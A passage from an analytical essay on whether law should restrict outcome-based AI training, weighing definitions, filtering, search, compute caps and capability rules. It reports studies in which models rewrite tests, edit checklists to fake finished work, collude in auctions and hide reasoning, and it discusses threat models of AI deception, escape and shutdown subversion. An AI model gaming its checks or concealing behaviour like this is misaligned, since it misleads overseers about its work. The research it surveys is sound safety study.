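with probability at least 1 − δ. Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts and |ℛ| the number of candidate functions. C measures how much more often π reaches any given situation and action than the behaviour that produced the records did. Four times as many attempts halve the bound. The result is surprising because a function could in principle get the totals right and the individual steps wrong, with errors that cancel out. The proof shows that such errors rarely survive when many different attempts pass through the same situation.

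That condition is a weakness when the theorem is applied to language models. If the "situation" is the whole text so far, two attempts rarely share the same situation, and C can become enormous. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on preferences between texts.

Their second result is more directly relevant to a definition. For any existing model μ, the advantage of an action is the expected result if μ takes over after that action, minus the expected result if μ takes over before it. Suppose last month's version of a coding assistant completes a certain task 50% of the time. After one particular edit, it completes the task 70% of the time, so the edit earns +0.2. A later edit lowers the figure to 65% and earns −0.05. If the task involves no chance, the scores add up to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 in any successful attempt and −0.5 in any failed one, so the total shows whether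 the attempt succeeded. Jia and colleagues prove that a system trained to maximise these step scores has the same best behaviour as one trained on the outcome itself, whichever model μ is. They also show that a similar score, the expected result after each action without the subtraction, can lead to worse behaviour.

MONA's one-step training does not add up the scores, which offers some protection. An appendix by Farquhar and colleagues shows that if the approval reward equals the expected future reward under an expert's behaviour, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But developers could use last month's version of the same model as the expert, measure the expected rewards by running it, and repeat the process every month. Each round of training would still optimise only one step ahead, but the sequence would be policy iteration, a standard form of reinforcement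 learning that converges on the behaviour with the highest reward. A definition applied to each update separately would not cover this process.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that every behaviour that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the final outcome if and only if, in each situation, all the actions with the highest total of present and future step rewards are also among the best actions for the outcome. The step rewards and outcome rewards need not be numerically similar.

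The researchers tested the condition on a task where they could calculate the best plan. An agent had to identify a hidden target and could first consult unreliable tools, but each use reduced its reward for a correct answer. Models trained on the outcome behaved most like the best plan. Models trained on a reward for immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that picks the tool with the highest immediate value. A third group, trained on step rewards designed to satisfy the condition, also behaved much like the best plan. The contrast between outcome training and immediate-progress training also appeared in a small pretrained language model that read the task in ordinary English.

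The researchers then varied how much credit a step received for later progress, from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best plan. Violations of the condition disappeared from the test situations between 0.90 and 0.95. In this task, a small amount of later credit did not produce outcome-seeking behaviour, which gives some support for a threshold instead of an absolute ban. The tasks were small and the researchers wrote the step rewards by hand, so these numbers should not go into a rule.

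A legal definition has to classify step scores by where they came from. If it counted them as outcome signals whenever they favoured the same actions as the outcome, it would penalise good judgement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with perfect foresight finds the best possible behaviour, even though the overseer has seen no results. That overseer's scores would still count as outcome signals under that test.

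### Objections

A limit based on the broad definition greatly reduces capability. In 2016, the Go-playing system AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to find such a move and will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training.

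A broad definition, applied strictly, would restrict training more than MONA does, because MONA still uses results. Its loan agent, for instance, earned a reward when its decision matched the label. The definition would therefore prohibit MONA, the leading example of a safer alternative. A drafter who wants to permit MONA must allow training on the result of a single step, which reopens the dispute over where a step ends.

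A commenter on the essay by Ought disputes the premise that avoiding outcomes makes systems safer. The commenter claims to be probably better able to predict the failures of a system optimised for a known goal in a known environment than those of an equally capable system made of thousands of lines of human-written rules. On this view, limited human attention should go into specifying the outcome well. The argument is strongest where the goal is easy to specify, and weaker for something like user satisfaction, where a flawed measure is the original problem.

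MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They advised increasing monitoring first, because people could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm. They made an exception for anyone who uses a monitor's verdict as a training reward, as in the loan task, and advised against ordinary long-horizon training in that case unless a model that hides its reasoning is tolerable.

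The correction they recommend, which they call patching, also uses observed results. The developer notices bad behaviour and changes the reward so that training stops encouraging it. Suppose a company finds that its agent has been sending phishing emails to make money, and retrains it to stop. The company has measured what happened after the model acted and used the finding to shape the model, which a limit based on the broad definition would forbid. Regulators would not want to forbid this. An exemption for correcting faults would allow it, but a developer could describe almost any improvement as correcting a fault, such as a low pass rate on coding tests.

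The same difficulty affects the research behind the definition. Farquhar and colleagues report that they chose hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, "so that both methods work". They looked at results and kept settings that gave good ones, much as a developer does when choosing a checkpoint. They say they did not tune the settings to a specific quantity, and choosing settings this way is ordinary scientific practice. Selection also affects how to read the evidence, because they kept the environments in which agents had learned to cheat under ordinary training. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, they expected ordinary training to teach collusion. The agents tried it, sometimes by hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but always returned to honest competition. The researchers described this environment in an appendix,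 not in the main results.

A strict broad definition would count choosing those hyperparameters as outcome-based training, even though the experiment was meant to show why observed results should stay out of approval. But if hyperparameters were exempt, a developer could try hundreds of settings and keep whichever produced the most profitable agent.

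## The case for regulating something other than the training method

The narrow definition doesn't cover filtered data, deployment feedback, checkpoint selection or search, and the broad one also restricts ordinary research practice. A legislator could conclude that the training method is the wrong thing to regulate. The law could instead cover a kind of system, the company that builds it, what the system can do, or how much computing went into it.

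### Why training methods make a poor target

Training methods change faster than statutes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its supporters expected the next generation of powerful models to need that much. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. These models also improve when they have more time to think about a question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

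An operation count is at least a number, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a law triggered by a less familiar technical property to be even harder to specify. Outcome-based training is such a property, and it raises questions much like those they list about counting compute. If a model trained on profits writes the training data for its successor, has the developer trained the successor on profits? If a developer tries reward training for a week, sees no gain and returns to an earlier checkpoint, does the week count? A statute would have to answer such questions in advance, and each state might answer them differently.

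Companies can also design around any answer, as the coding assistant's company did with its pledge. Regulators who expect this will audit training practices more closely, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the extra burden would bring a proportionate gain in safety.

An inspector who finds gaps in the developer's records cannot fill them by examining the finished model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of weights whose workings are effectively opaque to people. No laboratory can establish from those weights that the developer rewarded profit.

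### The kind of system

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose regulating long-term planning agents, meaning systems that plan towards a goal over a long period. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not its developer used reinforcement learning, and that testing a sufficiently capable one is unlikely to uncover these tendencies. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

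This rule closes a gap in the narrow definition because it covers an agent that learned to plan by imitating successful transcripts as well as one trained on reward. But a regulator still has to recognise a long-term planner, and a company could present its agent as a series of short tasks. If testing cannot settle whether an agent is a long-term planner, the regulator has to look at its design, the resources that went into it and how its developer trained it. Cohen and colleagues also want mandatory reporting, which could supply that evidence. Their rule avoids defining a forbidden method, but enforcing it would probably still require asking about training methods.

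### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure as an illustration. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. By contrast, regulators can approve a drug as a product because its maker seldom does anything that makes it more dangerous after it ships.

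Supervising the company also covers dangers that no rule about models would reach, such as a rival state stealing a secret algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that federal drafters are considering a similar category, the "large frontier developer".

The proposal specifies which developers the law covers but not what they must do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say that requirements of any strictness could follow. A law that covered only billion-dollar developers could also limit how they train, but it would then still need to define the restricted training. Supervisors with standing access could examine training practices without a detailed statutory definition, as bank examiners do with lending, but they would still need to know which practices should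 worry them.

### Measured capability

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company wants Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules, with common tests and independent assessment. The rules would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so coverage would also depend on who the developer is. OpenAI would remain free to choose its own training methods. This would benefit the company, which relies heavily on reward training, but that is no argument against the proposal.

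A capability rule concerns what people mostly fear, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and it doesn't become obsolete when developers find a new way to train. But capabilities are hard to measure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, starts with thresholds for compute and spending and tells the regulator to adopt a "workable" capability-based definition later, with technical help from the government's AI testing centre. Even supporters of the idea evidently don't think they have such a definition yet.

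Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would reward developers for not looking for them. ARI's proposal partly addresses this, because government examiners would inspect a company's safety practices as well as its test results, so they could discover that it had skipped a test. They would find it harder to catch a company that ran the test but made little effort to draw out the model's full ability.

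### Compute and restricted research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes developers are far from able to build superintelligence safely. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the ceiling. The drafters set the ceiling low as a precaution, because nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous.

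Computing power is easier to police than training methods because it depends on expensive, specialised chips. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors with physical access would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. If governments accepted that much inspection, they could see much more of a training run than the case against method-based rules assumes.

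A compute limit alone would not hold, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms and hardware. It aims to stop research that leads towards superintelligence while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think verification is feasible partly because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

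Inspectors would also check that training between the two thresholds used only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. So the proposal regulates methods even though it is built on counting operations. With a whitelist, the drafter describes what is allowed, and a new technique stays forbidden until somebody approves it. This deals with redesign better than a list of prohibited practices, but it delays harmless inventions and still requires the drafter to define the methods. In an online exchange about the draft, one of the drafters conceded that they had no good answers yet on the details of Article VIII.

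### Bans defined by the harm

A separate legal argument concerns bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across cognitive tasks. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, posted in September 2025, uses "outcome" to mean the disaster a law is supposed to prevent, rather than a training signal. Some campaigners want to ban anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, when nobody is left to enforce it.

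This is slightly overstated, since a court can judge in advance whether something *could* cause a disaster. But the court would have to rule on a question that divides experts, and a company could always find some who thought its system was safe.

The lawyer also worries that large companies would treat fines for breaking the ban as a cost of business. The EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those that manipulate people into harm. On the lawyer's reading, a company can still build these systems internally and faces a penalty after deployment. The lawyer expects large companies to go as close to the legal limit as they can, as they do with tax, and reckons that they avoid perhaps 80% of what tax law was meant to achieve.

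The proposed remedy is to copy nuclear treaties, which set limits on specific precursors, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The AI equivalents might be a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. A developer that crossed the line would be strictly liable, whatever it intended.

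Capability thresholds only partly avoid the objection about timing. An inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone has built a bomb, and an engineer can estimate a missile's range from its design, but nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will be able to copy itself. The developer has to train the model at least partly and then test it, and by then the dangerous system exists. Harm can also come before the test result. Lehane wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models break *during* development or evaluation, a rule that would be pointless if models were harmless until release. Regular tests during training, with the threshold set well below the dangerous level, would help if ability grows gradually, but less if it jumps.

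The lawyer expects companies to exploit compute caps, but they could also game a capability limit by training a model to score just under it. On timing alone, the argument favours rules about compute or method, which can apply before training starts. The precision it requires favours compute.

Legislators have begun to define AI systems by their capabilities. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

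The sponsors' press release, which ran as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower than the summary because it requires the system to *exceed* human performance across *most* domains. A model that only matched people at a wide range of office work would fall under the summary's wording but not the release's. Neither version mentions how the developer trained the system.

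The part about disempowering humanity runs into the lawyer's difficulty, because nobody can safely demonstrate that ability. The penalties do address the complaint about fines, since they include up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, however. The proposed federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Developers would normally remove them by patching, which the broad definition forbids.

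### Capability does not reveal aims

Suppose two trading agents earn the same profit in every test. One learned from its profits, and the other learned from reviewers who judged each trade before it was placed. A rule based on capability would treat them the same. But only the first agent's training could have rewarded spreading a false rumour, and the tests may never give either agent a good opportunity to spread one.

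Much of the support for this reply comes from opponents of method-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject rules about uses partly because dangerous properties will have been "baked into the model during training", where users can't see or correct them. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be certain how a model would act in situations that differ from its training. If tests cannot show what a model's aims are, a rule about aims may have to govern how those aims were formed.

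The training record does not reveal a model's aims either. It shows which habits training could have strengthened, but a model rewarded only with its overseers' approval may still have learned to flatter them. Behavioural tests sometimes reveal more. One exposed the hidden signal in the MONA loan task, but the researchers had planted the link to nationality themselves and so knew what to look for. A regulator testing a commercial model would not have that knowledge.

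The dispute therefore depends on whether testers can find bad aims that they did not already suspect. If they could do so reliably, there would be little reason to restrict training. They can't at present, so a limit on training is a reasonable precaution for systems able to do serious harm, though not for every chatbot. A law could use size or capability to determine which developers it covers, and then restrict how those developers train their systems.

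### The coding assistant under each alternative

Some supporters of these alternatives would accept leaving the coding assistant uncovered, because they think a product that can do little harm needs no special law. The gaps matter more to people who fear that the same habits will carry over into stronger models.

A rule about long-term planning agents would not cover an assistant that suggests one change at a time, so the company could use all four practices. If the company later had the assistant run software projects for months, the rule might apply. If it did, it would forbid both the version trained on reviewers' judgements and the version trained on test results.

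A developer-based rule would not apply to the company if it spent, say, $200 million a year on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend this because they want to exempt smaller firms. A company above the spending threshold would have to meet the law's requirements, but those might not cover filtering transcripts or learning from accepted suggestions.

A capability test would measure how well the assistant writes code or breaks into computers, but not whether it had learned to write programs that pass tests and fail afterwards. It could also underestimate what the product can do. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. An inspector who tested the model without the company's search system would measure 20%.

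A compute limit would miss most of what the company does. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of passing transcripts would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 4% of the level at which the draft treaty requires monitoring. If the authorities also counted the computing used to train the original model, the total could easily exceed the limit, and the company would need permission for any retraining, however it scored the results. Generating 16 programs and serving one that passes would count as running an existing model, which the treaty allows.

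## Whether filtered data and search do the same work as rewards

Defenders of the narrow definition claim that filtering and search change a model much less than rewards do. A few lines of algebra are enough to test most of this claim for checks that return pass or fail.

### One update, written two ways

Suppose a model writes answer y to a prompt with probability π(y), and an automatic check gives the answer a score r(y) of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The success rate q is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible answers. REINFORCE, the simplest form of reward training, moves the weights in the direction that raises q fastest, which is the gradient ∇q. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

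∇q = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y).

Failed answers contribute zero to this sum. Passing answers make up a fraction q of everything the model writes, so

∇q = q × (the average of ∇log π(y) over passing answers).

Fine-tuning on passing answers follows exactly the average on the right, because next-word training raises the log-probability of its examples. REINFORCE pushes the model in the same direction, but at a 10% success rate its step is a tenth as long. A developer can cancel that difference by changing the learning rate, which controls step length.

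*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this identity and concludes that REINFORCE is a special case of imitating successes, in which the developer draws fresh samples after every update. The difference is just as small with real batches. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the passing answers and divides by the number of samples, while the filtered version divides by the number of passes. If 4 of 16 answers are right, REINFORCE divides by 16 and the filtered version by 4.

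With several prompts, the result depends on how the developer fills the training set. Suppose the model solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the developer draws 1,000 answers to each. Training on every pass uses about 500 examples from the easy prompt and 10 from the hard one, and the combined update has the same direction as REINFORCE. If the developer instead keeps an equal number of passes for each prompt, the hard prompt's weight relative to the easy one rises 50-fold. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this version follows the gradient of log q instead of q, where q is the pass rate. According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gradient of log q is a weighted sum, over every k, of the gradients of the chance of passing at least once in k tries. Filtering with an equal quota therefore gives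 the most weight to the tasks the model passes least often, and it also suits a model that will later be used with search.

The identity also holds for long tasks, where y is a whole transcript. Training on a transcript that ends well raises the probability of every step in it. If lying in an email to a lidar supplier makes a good recommendation more likely, transcripts with the lie pass the filter more often and make up a larger share of the data after filtering. Filtering whole transcripts therefore credits early steps with later results, which Byrnes's cut was meant to prevent.

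### Where the two come apart

Training on passing answers matches REINFORCE only while the answers are sampled from the current model. If a developer collects one set of passing answers and trains on it for many steps, only the first step matches. After that, the model has changed but the data still comes from the old version, so training moves the model towards a fixed target, the old model's behaviour when it succeeded.

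Russo's example shows how little a model can gain from one round of imitating its successes. A model chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The better action makes up 50.5% of the successes, so a model that imitates them perfectly raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain. But each new round on fresh samples multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by about 1.02, and after about 230 rounds the model chooses it 99% of the time. Selection on fresh samples therefore accumulates, and the argument that only reward updates do is wrong. The same accumulation happens, though more slowly, when a company fine-tunes its assistant every night on that day's passing transcripts.

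Giving wrong answers negative scores, as DeepSeek's method does, matters less than it seems to. When samples come from the current model, subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the expected update. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising those of right answers lowers those of wrong ones even without negative scores.

When scores have three levels, a filter has to keep some, but not all, of the middle-scoring attempts to match the reward update. Suppose a developer gives 1 for an honest pass, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for cheating. A filter that keeps only honest passes treats failure and cheating alike. If the developer instead keeps every honest pass, half of the honest failures and no cheating, the expected update has the same direction as the reward update. Russo describes the same method for scores between 0 and 1, where the score becomes the chance of counting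 an attempt as a success.

Negative scores matter more when the developer reuses a fixed set of examples. Training can lower the log-probability of a recorded answer without limit, so repeated passes may damage the model, whereas imitating good answers has a natural stopping point. Developers who use reward training on old data need to correct for this risk and for differences between the model that produced the data and the current one.

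The identity fails in a different way when the filtered outputs come from another model. The student learns to imitate its teacher's successes, which may include tricks the student would never have found alone.

### How far one round can shift a model

If 10% of the answers to a prompt pass the filter, and the model learns in a single round to reproduce exactly the distribution of passing answers, each passing answer becomes ten times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new distribution. Here it is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits per example. This is the most that filtering can contribute if the model learns only the passing distribution. A model that memorises a few passing answers can move further, and the figure does not limit what the model does on other prompts.

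*RL's Razor* (2025) shows that keeping only a model's passing outputs for a prompt gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that always pass, so reward training cannot reach a perfect score on that prompt with a smaller shift. By this measure, perfect filtering is not a weaker form of reward training. Real fine-tuning falls short of perfect filtering, mainly because the model has to generalize what it learned to new prompts.

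Best-of-n shifts the distribution of outputs less abruptly. Rank every possible answer on a scale from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, and the best of n falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers have the same score, the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which works out as

log n − (n−1)/n nats,

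where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound. A simpler estimate of roughly log n is too high by (n−1)/n, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

| Selection | Shift in bits | Most that any one answer's probability can grow |
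|---|---|---|
| Keep passes, 50% success rate | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Keep passes, 10% success rate | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Keep passes, 1% success rate | 6.6 | 100 times |
| Best of 4 | 0.9 | 4 times |
| Best of 16 | 2.6 | 16 times |
| Best of 1,860 | 9.4 | 1,860 times |

The last row is the number of solutions that Lightman and colleagues ranked for each problem. Ties reduce these shifts. If the coding assistant solves a request 20% of the time and the company serves a passing program out of 16, the shift is about 2.1 bits, because at that pass rate a pass-or-fail check can't produce a shift of more than log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits.

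The last column matters most for safety. One round of filtering at a 10% pass rate can make a bad habit at most ten times as common, so a trick that appears in one transcript in 10,000 appears in at most one in 1,000 afterwards. This supports the view that a single round of light filtering is harmless, but it does not show that repeated rounds are safe.

The amount of selection also depends on the amount of data. Ten thousand independently filtered transcripts at a 10% pass rate carry up to 33,000 bits of selection, while a choice among 20 checkpoints supplies at most 4.3 bits. The model learns less than the 33,000 bits suggest, because many transcripts contain much of the same information.

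### Self-training, distilled search and tuned data filters

Developers have used this equivalence for years, often without calling it reinforcement learning. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the reasoning that led to right answers. Russo lists STaR and the post-training of Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of the same idea.

Expert iteration repeats this cycle, keeping attempts that score above a threshold and sometimes using the improved model for the next batch. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) calls expert iteration a reinforcement learning algorithm. A short review in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on correct samples often approaches the results of stronger reinforcement learning methods.

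Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, becomes more powerful when a search system acts as the teacher. The developer has the model generate many candidates, scores them, and fine-tunes the model to produce the winner at the first attempt. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a related way. A tree search improved on the network's choice of moves, and training taught the network to predict the search's choices, which made the next search stronger. For language models, *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) derives an update for a model that will always be used with best-of-n sampling. The update is much like REINFORCE but uses the selected samples in place of ordinary ones, so it trains the model to do well when its outputs are searched.

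Results can also influence pretraining data. A developer might build 50 filters for web text, train a small model on the output of each, and use the filter whose model scores best on a benchmark. Choosing one filter out of 50 adds at most about 5.6 bits of information from the benchmark to the whole corpus, but the benchmark scores then affect every later model trained on the filtered text.

Metagradients allow much finer control. The developer assigns a weight wᵢ to each training example, and the trained model's benchmark loss L depends on these weights. Differentiating through the training run gives ∂L/∂wᵢ, an estimate of how the loss would change if example i counted slightly more. The developer then raises the weights of useful examples, lowers the rest and trains again. The benchmark shapes the model through thousands or millions of these adjustments, even though the model never receives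 a reward and every example might be text that a person wrote years ago. As with architecture search, a broad definition should cover this only if the benchmark measures results of the model's actions, for instance by running code it wrote.

Choosing good training data without using outcomes is hard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) compared training sets for software-repair agents and found that the reward during training could not show which set was better. One filtered set produced the highest training reward but no average gain on held-out tasks. The paper sensibly recommends measuring data quality on held-out tasks. But if a developer uses those scores to choose a training set, the tasks are no longer held out, because their outcomes influence training.

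### Whether the hazards carry over

You can't tell from the size of a shift whether it makes the model worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) prove that picking the highest-scoring of several outputs increases misbehaviour if misbehaviour becomes more common as the score rises, and reduces it if misbehaviour becomes less common. In the first case, more candidates increase it further. For example, if a coding model passes its tests 10 times in 100, and three of the passes come from programs written to fool the tests, cheating appears in 3% of all attempts but in 30% of the filtered data.

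Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on this rule alone. They trained 108 models to misbehave in controlled ways, then fine-tuned them on the models' own outputs, chosen or revised by seven methods that reward agreement. This usually reduced reward hacking, and two of the methods did so in about 80% of runs. Sycophancy usually got worse, and the methods reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs. Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs without any selection produced much of the improvement in the other traits. The scores came from sources such as the model's confidence, not from real results, so the study tests the mechanics of self-training and provides little evidence about outcome signals.

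*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter based on outcomes. Its task gives a model several numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know when the model cheats.

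One study collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The filter could not remove o4-mini's cheating, because cheating passes the test, and about 1.2% of the kept attempts involved cheating. The study then fine-tuned smaller models on this data and gave them ordinary reward training on new puzzles.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reward training without the fine-tuning, and several others did after it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, almost never cheated at the start of reward training but ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the reward training, Qwen's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result under any condition.

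This experiment partly supports both sides. Reward training did nearly all of the amplifying of cheating, as defenders of the narrow definition would expect. But the same reward training was harmless without a small contamination that an outcome-based filter had let through. That cheating came from the teacher, and the filter applied almost no selection pressure, since it kept about 97.5% of attempts and could have made cheating at most 1.03 times as common. A stricter filter, such as one that keeps the top 10%, might have produced more cheating by itself, but this experiment did not include one.

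The fine-tuning also affected which trick the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through rewards alone changed the target. The cheating then spread to ordinary programming problems. On a standard set of these, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The cheating solutions often copied expected answers from the visible tests instead of rewriting them.

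Training data can teach a model bad habits even after perfect filtering, according to *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers then drew ten answers for each problem, kept honest ones, and checked the result partly by hand, which left 146 honest examples.

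Fine-tuning the model on these examples with the original prompt attached reduced cheating, as expected. Fine-tuning it with a neutral prompt instead raised cheating well above the baseline on new problems of the same kind. The model's written reasoning probably explains much of this increase. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32%, even though the final program was honest. Training on this reasoning without the prompt that had provoked it taught the model to reason the same way unprompted.

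This training increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Both still cheated more than they did after training with the original prompt. Azarbal and colleagues tested only one kind of task and think the mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat today. The finding still complicates a definition, because a developer that filters out every bad outcome may still pass on the reasoning behind bad outcomes, and an inspector who looks only at the scores would find nothing wrong.

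In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. If this worked reliably, no filter on content could stop a trait from passing between generations of a model.

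Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning fragile. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and varied the size of the LoRA adapter, a small add-on that developers can train instead of changing all of a model's weights. In the test for wolves, the model named the animal in 8.9% of answers before training. The best adapter size raised this to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Africa and Mani left subliminal learning out of their study because they could not produce it reliably. It could still occur in commercial systems, since the original report found it in OpenAI models trained through a service whose methods are not public. A drafter should probably not base a rule on it.

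Filters that keep only the very best results can favour luck over reliability. Russo simulated 100 options, 99 of them volatile and mediocre on average, and one that reliably did well. A moderately high threshold favoured the reliable option, but an extreme one favoured the volatile options because they sometimes produced very good results by luck. A company that fine-tunes a trading agent on its most profitable days could therefore teach it to take big risks.

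### Search that leaves the weights alone

Search at run time selects outputs without changing the model's dispositions, but it can still deliver harmful results. The scoring rule may reward something slightly different from what the company wants, and a larger search finds more of the cases where the two differ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by treating one reward model as the truth and training weaker ones to imitate it. Choosing the best output according to a weak copy often improved the true score at first and then lowered it as the number of samples grew. In some cases the true score fell from the start. The problem was worse when the copy had been trained on less data. With a softer selection rule, tuned to the right strength, the true score reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat.

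The bound on best-of-n limits how often independent sampling can find a rare trick. If the model writes a certain kind of test-fooling program once in 10,000 attempts, a best-of-16 system serves one at most 0.16% of the time. With 1,860 attempts, there is about a 17% chance that at least one contains the trick, in which case the search will serve it if nothing else scores higher.

This bound does not apply to a search that learns between attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues asked 2024 OpenAI models to complete research tasks and update a checklist. A model could earn the reward only by editing the checklist to make unfinished work look finished. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its score, reflected on how to improve and tried again in the same conversation, with no change to its weights. GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of these longer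 sessions. The rate reached 97% for more capable models.

The habit disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the conversation. If the company puts successful reflections into future prompts, the habit persists without any training. If the company fine-tunes on the winning outputs every night, it is doing expert iteration, and if it chose those outputs by whether customers accepted them, it is also training on deployment feedback.

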